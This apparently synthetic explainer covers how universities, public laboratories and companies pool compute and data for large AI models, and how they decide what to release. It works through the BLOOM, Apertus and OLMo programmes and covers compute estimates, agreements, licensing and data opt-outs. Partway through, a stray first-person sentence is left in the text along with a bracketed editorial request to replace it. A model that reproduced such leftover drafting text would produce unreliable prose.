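# Collaboration between universities, research laboratories and companies on large AI programmes, and its effect on openness and safety

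## Why AI research is pooled, and what institutions share

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts gradually until the model predicts its training data well. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, a huge stock of text or scientific data, and engineers who have done it before. Few institutions have all of these, so universities, public research laboratories and companies pool them. The arrangements range from a formal consortium, in which separately managed institutions work on a shared programme under agreed rules, to a company giving a research group free computer time.

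The better-known programmes include BLOOM, a language model that a volunteer collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022; Apertus, a Swiss language model released in 2025; and the Genesis Mission, through which the US government has been connecting its national laboratories with universities and AI companies. The partners in each programme had to decide how much of their work to publish. That decision affects safety because outsiders can both inspect and misuse a model they can download.

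AI researchers have long shared their work. Mathew and Soete, in *Open Science in an Age of Nationalised Scientific Purpose*, trace AI's recent progress to resources that researchers in universities, public institutes and firms gave away: test datasets such as ImageNet, software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and the design of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Datasets and software can be copied at almost no cost, but a chip can only do one group's work at a time. An institution that contributes computer time to a joint training run therefore has less for its own work, and usually wants something in return.

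### What each party brings

Universities bring researchers and students, including specialists whom AI companies rarely employ in large numbers, such as linguists who study languages with few speakers. They also bring independence, because an academic with a secure post and no product to sell can publish a result that embarrasses a developer, although this gets harder when the developer supplies the chips or the model used in the research.

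Public laboratories contribute data from their experiments, along with supercomputers that governments bought for science in general. Companies contribute chips, finished models, engineers and money, on a scale that no public body currently matches. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute (processing capacity) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for partnership with private firms on the ground that they have critical capabilities the government lacks.

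Companies also produce most of the notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 for 2025, of which companies produced 87 (91.6%), universities produced one, and companies and universities together produced five. Epoch AI's staff select the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, and the totals vary between versions. The report credits the United States with 50 models and China with 30, while the web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35. The data therefore support only a rough estimate of industry's share, about nine in ten.

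Even projects that intend to publish everything tend to do the expensive part in private. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* and found that a small, selected group does most of the early work. Wide participation comes after release, when anyone can adapt or test the finished model. BLOOM was one of the few exceptions.

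### How much compute a model takes

The size of a training run has a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. N is the number of parameters. D is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer first multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. It then works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about 4 more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

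*BLOOM* (2022), the project's own paper, gives the model's size as 176 billion parameters. With the usual figure of 366 billion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 1.76×10¹¹ × 3.66×10¹¹, or about 3.9×10²³ FLOP. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP. Its developers report 6.74×10²⁴ in *Apertus* (2025), based on a more detailed count, so the formula's result is within 7% of theirs. For Llama 3 405B, which Meta released for download in 2024, the database *Compute-intensive models* shows the same calculation, and the result agrees with the figure in Meta's paper.

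Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch AI calls this the largest known training run.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND, in FLOP | Grok 4 estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9×10²³ | about 1,300 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10²⁵ | about 13 |
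| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10²⁴ | about 80 |

Apertus has well under half of BLOOM's parameters but took 16 times the compute to train, because it was trained on about 41 times as many tokens. Grok 4, released within a few months of Apertus, used about 80 times as much compute as Apertus did. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a factor of 80 corresponds to a little under three years, which is roughly how far a well-funded public project was behind the leading models in compute in 2025.

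The Apertus developers estimate that repeating their main run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips and use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 18 years on the same chips at the same pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading machines have more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

The formula behind these comparisons covers only the main training run. It leaves out failed attempts, preliminary experiments and the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Developers of closed models, who keep the weights to themselves, often don't publish N or D. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* infers the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from remarks about what it cost to train, giving a range of 1.1×10²⁵ to 1.0×10²⁶, a factor of nine. The largest known model may also not be the largest, because a company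 could since have trained a bigger one without disclosing it.

A model's quality also depends on more than compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection of the training data. The evidence is limited to those benchmarks, but it suggests that a project with good data can get more from a small machine than the table implies.

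Still, I can't be the public supercomputer that closes a gap of this size.

 (That last sentence is a drafting slip; please replace it with: "Still, no existing public supercomputer closes a gap of this size.")

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) concluded that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the money for the largest future training runs, and proposed that the United States and its allies carry out these runs jointly with companies. Belfield assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. If so, pooling gives public institutions their own model some years behind the leaders, and they depend on companies for access to anything newer.

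### What the partners sign

News of a "partnership" can refer to any of several kinds of agreement, and they commit the parties to very different things.

A memorandum of understanding records an intention and normally obliges neither side to spend money or deliver anything. The US Department of War and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university science, set one up in 2026. The department's press release, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, describes a framework to "explore and coordinate opportunities" within each body's priorities and available resources. The joint interests it lists include AI Forge, at $40 million, which is roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in nine hours.

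A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property but cannot pay the partner, although the partner can pay the laboratory. The parties agree in advance who may use any inventions, and they can keep results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. Neither side promises that the research will succeed.

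With a grant, a funder pays an institution to do research for a stated purpose. The institution must spend the money on that purpose, report on it and meet the grant's conditions, but it does not owe the funder a working product. The conditions can greatly affect a university's other relationships, as the rules on foreign partners described below show.

Under user-facility access, outside researchers can use a public machine, usually after reviewers have ranked their proposals. The laboratory must give them an allocation of time, and they must follow its rules. The US Department of Energy rewards openness unusually directly at its facilities, where it generally gives free time to researchers who intend to publish and charges the full cost to those who want to keep their results to themselves.

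An in-kind contribution consists of computing credits, software, model access or staff time instead of money. The accompanying terms specify what the giver must provide, often a fixed quantity for a fixed period. When donated credits run out, a university that relies on them may have to start paying or move its work to another machine. The contribution does not by itself allow the company to veto publication or require it to reveal how its model works.

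### Openness is several decisions

Partners who have trained a model can decide separately whether to publish the paper, the code, the weights, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the data and the training logs. The paper explains the method, and the code lets others check what the developers ran. The weights let others run and modify the model, and the checkpoints let them study when an ability appeared during training. Outsiders need the data to establish whether it included the questions in a test. The logs record crashes and restarts, which papers tend to leave out.

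An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if nothing else is released. A fully open model also comes with its training code, documentation and data, or the means to rebuild the data. The distinction matters because developers like to call their models open. Linåker and colleagues describe complaints of "openwashing", in which a company markets a model under a restrictive licence as open source. Data is often the hardest part to release, even for partners who want to, because other people may hold the copyright or have privacy claims.

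Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, describes six levels of AI release, from fully closed to fully open. A fully closed system can be used only by its developer. In a gradual or staged release, the developer widens access over time by releasing larger models or admitting more users. Hosted access lets people use the model through the developer's website, while cloud or API access lets them connect their own software to it. The last two levels are downloadable models and fully open ones. Most commercial chatbots fall in the middle of this range, since the public can use them but cannot inspect the underlying model.

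The gradient shows that "open or closed?" is a poor question, but it is less useful for describing a project that publishes its weights and hides its data, because a single scale allows that project only one position. The Model Openness Framework, which Linåker and colleagues also discuss, deals with this by grading a model on which components its developers have released.

### Three reasons for withholding

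Developers who hold something back usually cite the risk of misuse, national security or commercial advantage. The worry about misuse is that anyone could do harm with the model; Belfield mentions cyber-weapons and biological weapons. National security concerns particular states, since a model that is harmless in a hobbyist's hands may still be worth keeping from a rival's military. Commercial advantage concerns competitors, who could save years of work by copying.

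Who still has access to a model is a clue to why its developer restricted it. If the developer admits vetted biologists of any nationality, the likely reason is concern about misuse. Rules based on a researcher's citizenship or employer suggest a concern about national security. If any paying customer can use the model but the training recipe stays secret, commercial interest is probably a large part of the reason.

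The check is not decisive, because the reasons overlap. Stolen weights would hurt a company's business and might also help criminals or a foreign state. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop organised cybercriminals or its own insiders. A company below that level has a sound security reason to keep its weights private, and also a financial reason to cite security. Companies can also have commercial reasons to release weights. Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's open-weight Llama models by saying that wider use would make them better.

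### Directive 189 and the problem of weights

A Cold War rule still governs much of what institutions share from research funded by the US government. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in September 1985. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology on campuses. A National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson had found that technology was leaking, but that universities and open publication contributed little to it.

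The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, defined as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the research must be classified, and the funding agency must consider classification before making the award. Agencies may restrict unclassified work only as US statutes provide.

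That exception is broad. An early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned of a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. Congress has since barred the Defense Department from funding fundamental research in collaboration with listed foreign institutions, subject to waivers. The list had 130 entries in August 2026, when the department gave universities two weeks to audit their foreign ties, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026).

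Joint projects can lose an exemption from export controls. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that technology arising from fundamental research is exempt from the controls on dual-use goods if the researchers intend to publish it. The exemption generally lasts only while they accept no proprietary or security restrictions on the results. A university that lets a company partner block publication may therefore need a licence before it shares the technology with some of its own foreign researchers.

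Model weights fit this scheme badly. The definition depends on what researchers ordinarily publish, and developers have no settled custom for weights. Some post them for anyone to download, while others guard them as their main asset. Weights are also closer to a working machine than to a finding. Reproducing a paper's result takes skill, money and time, whereas someone who downloads a model can run it the same day on suitable hardware.

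Timing is also a problem, because the directive asks agencies to decide on classification before making an award. As Belfield points out, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A review after release may come too late, since nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded. Developers can also release a model by degrees, for example by letting vetted researchers use it through a service without giving them the weights, but classification offers agencies no equivalent.

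The directive also covers only federally funded research, so it doesn't apply to a company that trains a model with its own money. A joint project may combine a federal grant, a public supercomputer and a company's private weights. The directive's drafters anticipated something like this in 1985, when they noted that as partnerships between government, universities and industry grew, "a more significant problem may well develop".

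## BLOOM: a thousand researchers and a French public supercomputer

The French state provided the computer time for BLOOM, so Directive 189 had no bearing on it. Its builders had also decided to publish the model long before it existed. In early 2021, outsiders could use GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, only through the company's service. According to the paper *BLOOM*, only one non-corporate group outside China, the volunteer collective EleutherAI, was then developing large models of the same type. BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, set out to train a model of GPT-3's size in dozens of languages and let anyone download it.

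### A grant of computer time

*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the project's study of itself, traces the idea to talks in late 2020 and early 2021. The talks involved Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a French-American start-up whose website hosts AI models and datasets; Stéphane Requena of GENCI, which owns the Jean Zay supercomputer; and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the centre that operates it for the CNRS, France's national research organisation. They asked what the machine's nearly 2,700 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, could offer the field, and soon settled on a language model of around 100 billion parameters. They objected that companies trained existing models in private, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm.

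The group then applied for a large grant of time on Jean Zay, naming openness, inclusion and responsibility as its values. The grant paid only for computing, and BigScience had no budget for wages or for licences to copyrighted text.

The public bodies, Hugging Face and the volunteers had different reasons for taking part. In GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022), GENCI's president credits a recent extension of Jean Zay for the success, and a minister looks forward to new applications. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models through its site. The volunteers told Akiki and colleagues that they wanted to learn something or believed in the goals, and Akiki and colleagues suggest visibility, job prospects and co-authorship as other likely motives.

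BigScience never became a legal entity because setting one up would have taken too long, though the organisers considered it several times. Staying informal let researchers at companies join without getting approval from their whole management chain, but it deterred companies whose lawyers wanted a legal entity to deal with. The notes published with the model describe the collaborators as volunteers or people who had an agreement with their employer (BigScience, 2022).

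### Thirty working groups and one deadline

The project started with ten working groups and ended with thirty. Some dealt with the model's design and the engineering of the training run, and others with data, evaluation, law, ethics or the carbon footprint. Each group had a few chairs, who organised its work and held a call with the other chairs every two weeks. Anyone in the project could read the working documents.

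Groups made decisions by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise before moving on. Written discussion came first so that people in distant time zones could take part. The organisers found that they still needed live meetings for anything subtle, and no meeting time suited people on every continent.

The ethical charter shows how slow this could be. Its drafters knew that participants would rank values differently and looked for a text everyone could accept. Few people joined in until there was a first draft to debate. The organisers used a questionnaire to adopt the final version. This reached people who had no time for the debates, but left less room to discuss individual points.

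The dates of the computing slot determined when the training data had to be ready. Ideally, the data groups would have agreed on rules for handling data, then looked for sources, then cleaned and analysed the text, and finally revised the rules in light of what they had found. To meet the deadline, they did much of this work at the same time, "with more or less success", as Akiki and colleagues put it. The group published a design for an international organisation through which the owners of texts could control their use, but did not have time to set it up before training began.

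BigScience was a bottom-up collaboration, but when its volunteers could not reach consensus before a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to settle the matter. Two of the company's employees also worked as programme managers, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have got as far without the company's help.

### How many people took part

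GENCI's announcement mentions a thousand researchers, and other project documents mention 60 countries. Akiki and colleagues report that over 1,200 people registered and received access to the discussion channels. They traced a direct contribution to something BigScience released for 365 of them, or at most 30%. Their map shows 308 people with traced contributions, living in 38 countries. They do not explain the difference of 57, though missing information about where people lived would account for it.

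The 308 are people whose work is visible in a published product, so the count can miss those who only argued over the charter or recruited others. It also gives the same weight to a person who documented one dataset as to an engineer who spent months on the training run. Contributors are counted in the country where they live, so a Kenyan linguist living in Paris counts towards France. A map of contributors also cannot show who made the decisions.

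The study's survey is weaker evidence because only 24 people answered, and those who had stopped taking part were probably less likely to reply. Almost 70% of respondents said they would join a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out.

### ROOTS: who chose the text and who may see it

The training data, called ROOTS, is 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 languages, 13 of them programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project assembled it. Participants selected and documented the sources for 62% of the corpus, measured in bytes. The rest came from OSCAR, a multilingual collection taken from a public archive of web pages.

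The organisers began with eight of the world's most spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers. Any three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it, provided they chose the sources and guided the processing. Participants catalogued 252 sources at hackathons run with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Others proposed websites they considered important in their region, and the engineers retrieved those pages from the archive.

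BigScience added web text from OSCAR partly because earlier models had relied on such text, and a model trained without it would have been hard to compare with them. It also needed more text, because the hand-picked sources were about a third short of what the computing budget could use. Fluent speakers of 13 languages set the filters that removed spam, pornographic advertising and machine-generated pages. The filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. A separate program deleted email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers from the web text.

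Despite this care, the languages in ROOTS are unevenly represented, so their number is a poor measure of how well a model can handle them. English makes up 30% of the corpus, simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%. GENCI advertised some twenty African languages, but the Niger-Congo languages total about 0.4 gigabytes, or 0.03% of the corpus. Chitumbuka, spoken mainly in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, about the length of a novella.

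Laurençon and colleagues also report that a processing bug left the GitHub code collection with only programs under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. A developer that kept its data secret would have been under no pressure to mention the bug.

Authors, publishers and archives kept the rights to the text BigScience collected, and the project asked for explicit permission where it could, for example from the newspaper *Le Monde*. The engineers kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so that they could follow each one's terms. As a result, the public can directly download 223 of the corpus's 498 components. Licences, privacy risks or agreements with the custodians prevented direct download of the others, but researchers with a relevant project can apply for access through a form. Laurençon and colleagues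 describe the release as gated, with users committing to the ethical charter.

The 223 components are 45% of the total, but components vary so much in size that their share of the text could be quite different. BLOOM only partly fits the definition of a fully open model, because anyone can get the weights, the code, the list of sources and the engineers' log, but not the complete training text. BigScience held back data because of other people's rights, not because of concerns about misuse, national security or commercial advantage.

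### Three and a half months on 384 chips

BLOOM's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, while each GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers had to divide the model. BigScience combined three methods to train it on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different groups of GPUs, and each group passes its results to the next. Data parallelism makes several copies of the divided model, feeds each copy different text and synchronises them after every step.

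Training took about three and a half months and 1,082,990 GPU-hours, according to *BLOOM*. That is about what 416 GPUs would use in 108 days, so the figure appears to include the 32 GPUs the engineers kept in reserve. They needed the reserve because one or two GPUs failed every week. The system saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a failure lost little progress. The longest interruptions, of five to ten hours, came from a software bug and disk space problems.

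In an earlier experiment on older chips, a 104-billion-parameter model repeatedly became unstable and did not recover. The engineers blamed a number format that could not represent very large values. The A100 chips used for BLOOM supported a format with a wider range, and its training run had only one sudden jump in error, from which it soon recovered.

During the training run, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. BigScience could not redesign a model that was already in training, so it added 25 billion tokens of repeated text to the planned 341 billion. BLOOM was still trained on only about two tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly twenty suggested by the DeepMind results.

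*BLOOM* compares the electricity use and emissions of the training run with those of similar models, inferring some of the figures from other developers' papers:

| Model | Parameters | Electricity | CO₂-equivalent emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 1,287 MWh | 502 tons |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 1,066 MWh | 352 tons |
| OPT (Meta) | 175 billion | 324 MWh | 70 tons |
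| BLOOM | 176 billion | 433 MWh | 25 tons |

Training BLOOM used a third more electricity than training OPT but caused about a third of the emissions, because of France's nuclear power stations. The French grid emitted 57 grams of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 231 for the grid that supplied OPT's training. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, compares models' emissions at the US average of 385 grams, and at that rate BLOOM's 433 MWh would have caused about 167 tons.

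The 25 tons cover only the electricity for the final run. Manufacturing the equipment adds 11 tons and the computing cluster's idle consumption adds another 45, for a total of 81. The final run produced about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing, and trial runs and evaluation produced the rest.

Because BigScience published all this, others can test their methods against it. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates the footprint of many models from incomplete information. Its estimate for BLOOM was 220 tons, against published values of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. Most of its other checks came out much closer. Still, an outsider who has to guess where a company trained its model could easily be off by a factor of three.

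### How BLOOM compared with the models of 2022

On HELM, a test suite from Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford, BLOOM roughly matched GPT-3 in English, two years after GPT-3 appeared. It scored below OPT and newer company models, including one from Anthropic. It did better than most models on fairness but was slightly more toxic than average.

On SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, BLOOM generally did worse than OPT when given only the question, but matched or beat it when also given one worked example. On many of these tasks, both models' average scores were close to what guessing would give, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

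Translation was a better test of what BigScience had set out to do. *BLOOM* compares its model with M2M-100, which was built only for translation, and scores each output by its overlap with a human translation. On one test set, BLOOM led by 45.0 to 42.0 from English into French and by 37.4 to 30.4 from Swahili into English, but it was nearly 290 times the size of the M2M-100 version used, which had 615 million parameters. On another set, M2M-100 led by 43.8 to 34.2 from English into French. Between Swahili and Yoruba, BLOOM scored about 1, too low to be useful, and M2M-100 did hardly better.

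BLOOM solved 15.5% of a standard set of programming problems at the first attempt. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, with about a ninth of the parameters, solved 15.4%, and OpenAI's specialised Codex solved 28.8%.

It is hard to say how much the collaborative method affected these scores. BigScience trained BLOOM on little text for its size, and 70% of that text was not English, while most of the rival models and many of the tests were English. BigScience then trained the model further on instructions for many tasks, and the resulting version, BLOOMZ, did far better on unfamiliar tasks in several languages when given no examples.

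### A licence with thirteen forbidden uses

Anyone could download BLOOM, including people who meant to do harm. BigScience tried to limit that harm with a Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, dated 19 May 2022. The licence covers the model's weights, while the source code is under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence. The model is free to use, including commercially.

The *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022), reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, forbids thirteen uses of the model. Several involve conduct that many countries already punish: breaking any applicable law, exploiting minors, defaming or harassing people, impersonating them, and spreading harmful falsehoods or personal information. Users may not publish the model's text without stating that a machine generated it. Three clauses prohibit discrimination based on behaviour or personality, discrimination on legally protected grounds,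 and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. The others prohibit using the model for fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, for medical advice, or for information to be used in justice, policing, immigration or asylum.

The licence's restrictions are meant to keep applying when others adapt and share the model. A company that modifies BLOOM and distributes the result must include the same restrictions in its own agreement as an enforceable provision and give recipients a copy of the licence. Distribution includes offering the model as an online service and passing on a "derivative", which the licence defines broadly enough to include a new model trained to imitate BLOOM's output. Apart from the restrictions, the company can choose its own terms.

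The restrictions in BLOOM's licence carried over to at least one derived model, the chatbot BLOOMChat. In *Query About license*, a Hugging Face user called danish asked BLOOMChat's developers why they had modified the Apache licence instead of using a RAIL one. The developers replied that they preferred to stay close to Apache but had kept the restrictions that BLOOM's licence required.

The licence is weak on enforcement. Paragraph 7 gives the licensor the right to restrict a violator's use "remotely or otherwise" (BigScience, 2022). That could work against someone who uses BLOOM through a hosted service, but not against someone who runs a downloaded copy on a private machine. In the second case the licensor would have to go to court, and the licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a group of volunteers with no legal entity.

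Derived models make the licence even harder to enforce. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and a stranger uses the improved version to harass him. Mitchell asks whether he could sue the stranger, whether BigScience could, and whether BigScience could sue the company for failing to act.

In the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide to a later version of the licence for other models, its designers leave enforcement to whoever adopts the licence. They argue that the possibility of a lawsuit deters misuse even if nobody sues, but concede that written restrictions may not be enough. The threat probably deters firms with a reputation and a legal department more than it deters anonymous harassers.

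### Whether that counts as open

BLOOM's licence does not meet the usual definition of open source because it does not allow use in every field. ScanCode LicenseDB therefore classifies it as "Proprietary Free".

yjernite, in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, invited comments on BigScience's behalf, and a researcher called murawaki supplied a concrete objection. He works on hiding secret messages in innocent-looking text, a technique that could help people get round censorship. It fails if the text carries a notice that a machine wrote it, which is what the licence demands. The first restriction seems to make matters worse for such users, since evading censorship is illegal in many of the places where people need to do it.

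The designers answer that a licence can be open without being responsible. They point out in *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, an OECD catalogue entry that the OECD has not vetted, that an open licence does nothing to make people use the material responsibly. They say they chose the restrictions because of the model's technical limitations and because of ethical and legal concerns, drawing on the charter and the EU's coming AI Act. The RAIL Initiative uses "open" to mean free access and the freedom to pass on the model and its derivatives, provided the restrictions go with them. People whose use is forbidden but harmless can ask the licensor for an exception.

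The critics are right about the terminology, which is part of the dispute. The designers have a stronger case on substance, because the realistic alternative in 2022 was often a licence like OPT's, which allowed only research use. But the exception procedure needs a licensor who can respond to requests, and a dispersed group of volunteers is badly placed to judge them for years after the project has ended.

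### What others took up, and what the organisers would change

BLOOM's licence may have been more widely used than the model itself. The RAIL Initiative calls it the first open licence written specifically for a machine-learning model. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted it for their own release in 2022. BigCode, a successor project on models for programming, also adapted it for its *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* licence.

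BigScience also produced data-cleaning tools, a collection of prompts for training and testing models, and at least 16 papers besides those on ROOTS and BLOOM. Some working groups became separate projects, including one on historical texts, and a consortium on speech and text models obtained European funding. These results depended on letting participants pursue work that was not needed for the main model.

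Most survey respondents, when asked what they would do differently, wanted more steering, more funding and the chance to join earlier. Newcomers had trouble navigating the many groups and channels, and communication was much worse between groups than within them. Akiki and colleagues recommend that future projects appoint programme managers from the start and work out in advance which tasks depend on others.

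They also concede that "significantly fewer participants" could have trained a multilingual model. It would have taken some of the modelling groups, the engineers, and people to filter an existing web collection. This largely explains why later open projects mostly relied on smaller core teams, as Linåker and colleagues found in their interviews. A training run has a fixed start date and tightly connected tasks, and paid staff can meet a deadline without first consulting thirty groups. Apertus and the Allen Institute's OLMo both came from institutions that could assign their own people to the work.

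However, a small team filtering a web collection would not have reproduced ROOTS, because choosing sources in 46 languages and deciding what counts as spam in Bengali required people who could read those languages. BigScience's experience suggests opening this work to many contributors and finishing it before the allocated computing time begins.

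## Apertus and OLMo: fully open models on public and donated computers

Paid staff at established institutions built Apertus and OLMo, two families of fully open language models, so neither project had to coordinate hundreds of volunteers as BLOOM's organisers did. Both projects still had to find computers. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, trained Apertus on an existing supercomputer owned by the Swiss public. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle had been releasing OLMo models for over a year when it won a 2025 US award combining government money with a contribution from the chip maker Nvidia.

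### More than a third of a supercomputer

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, the third partner in Apertus, granted the project time on its Alps computer. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips, and the larger Apertus model was trained on between 2,048 and 4,096 of them, or up to 38% of the machine, for several months. *Apertus* puts the main run at about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. Researchers from several other Swiss universities also contributed, and lawyers from the firm Vischer advised the team.

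The developers first planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and later extended the run to 15 trillion. They could extend it because their schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, did not require them to choose the length of the run in advance. They did not have time to find the best learning rate for the 70-billion-parameter model, and they suspect they set it too low. That may help explain why it scored only modestly above the 8-billion-parameter version, a smaller gap than in most other model families.

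### Applying new opt-outs to old web pages

Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away with a file called robots.txt. Many added rules against AI crawlers only recently, after public archives had already saved years of their pages. Developers who check robots.txt at all usually check it when a page is crawled, so a site that objected in 2024 can still have its 2015 pages in a training set.

The Apertus team applied websites' objections to AI crawling retroactively. It checked the million English domains and the million domains in other languages that contributed the most text to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public collections of web text. Where a site's January 2025 robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers from some content, the team deleted that content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

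The method only works for objections that the team could find. Text stayed in if the site was too small to make the ranking, had gone offline or had no robots.txt. A newspaper's rule doesn't cover copies of its articles on other sites. An owner who objected in February 2025 was too late for the first Apertus. Version 1.5 starts from the first version's weights, so a newer objection can affect only the text added since.

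Still, a loss of 4% to 8% suggests that a developer can respect opt-outs without running out of text. The loss in quality could be larger, since professional publishers are probably more likely to opt out than the average site.

The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. It trained classifiers to find toxic pages in nine of the 1,811 languages in the training data, and removed the most toxic 5% in each of the nine.

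### Training the model not to recite

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which creates copyright and privacy problems. In ordinary training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, and a passage that appears many times gradually sticks. The Apertus team used a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the feedback:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

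L is the error that training is meant to reduce. P is the probability the model assigns to the correct token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts towards L and 0 if the method skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Skipped tokens stay in the model's input, but training never corrects the model's predictions of them.

The software chooses the gaps by running the previous 50 tokens through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same number. For about 2% of tokens, the result means "skip", and the model gets no feedback on them. Because the choice depends only on the text, a passage has the same gaps every time it appears. If the gaps were random, a model that saw the passage often enough would learn all of it.

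A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model had a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, it would reproduce the passage without a mistake about once in a thousand attempts. Some gaps are much easier to guess, but a single wrong guess can make the rest of the text diverge from the original.

To test the method, the developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the finished model the beginning of each passage and measured how much of its continuation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.18 however often the model had seen the passage, the same as for passages it had never seen.

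The model reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted passages largely intact, with scores of at least 0.7. All 22 were from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. The web data contained many other copies of these works with different line breaks or spacing. Changing one token alters the hash, so the gaps fall in different places in each copy, and the model can learn from one copy the tokens left out of another. The protection is therefore weakest for the most widely copied texts. These 22 are out of copyright, but popular song lyrics might well have the same problem.

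### What the Swiss team published

BigScience had to withhold much of BLOOM's training text because other people owned it. The Apertus team largely avoided this problem by starting from collections that others had already published. It released the scripts that rebuild its filtered version of them, along with the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, test suite, toxicity classifiers and planted passages. According to Hack Apertus, the project's series of programming events, the model is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not prohibit the uses that BLOOM's licence does.

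The team also published its mistakes. Late in training, it switched to a less precise number format that made the run about 26% faster. After about 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and the old format. Another public project can now avoid using computer time on the same experiment, or at least know what to watch for if it tries the format.

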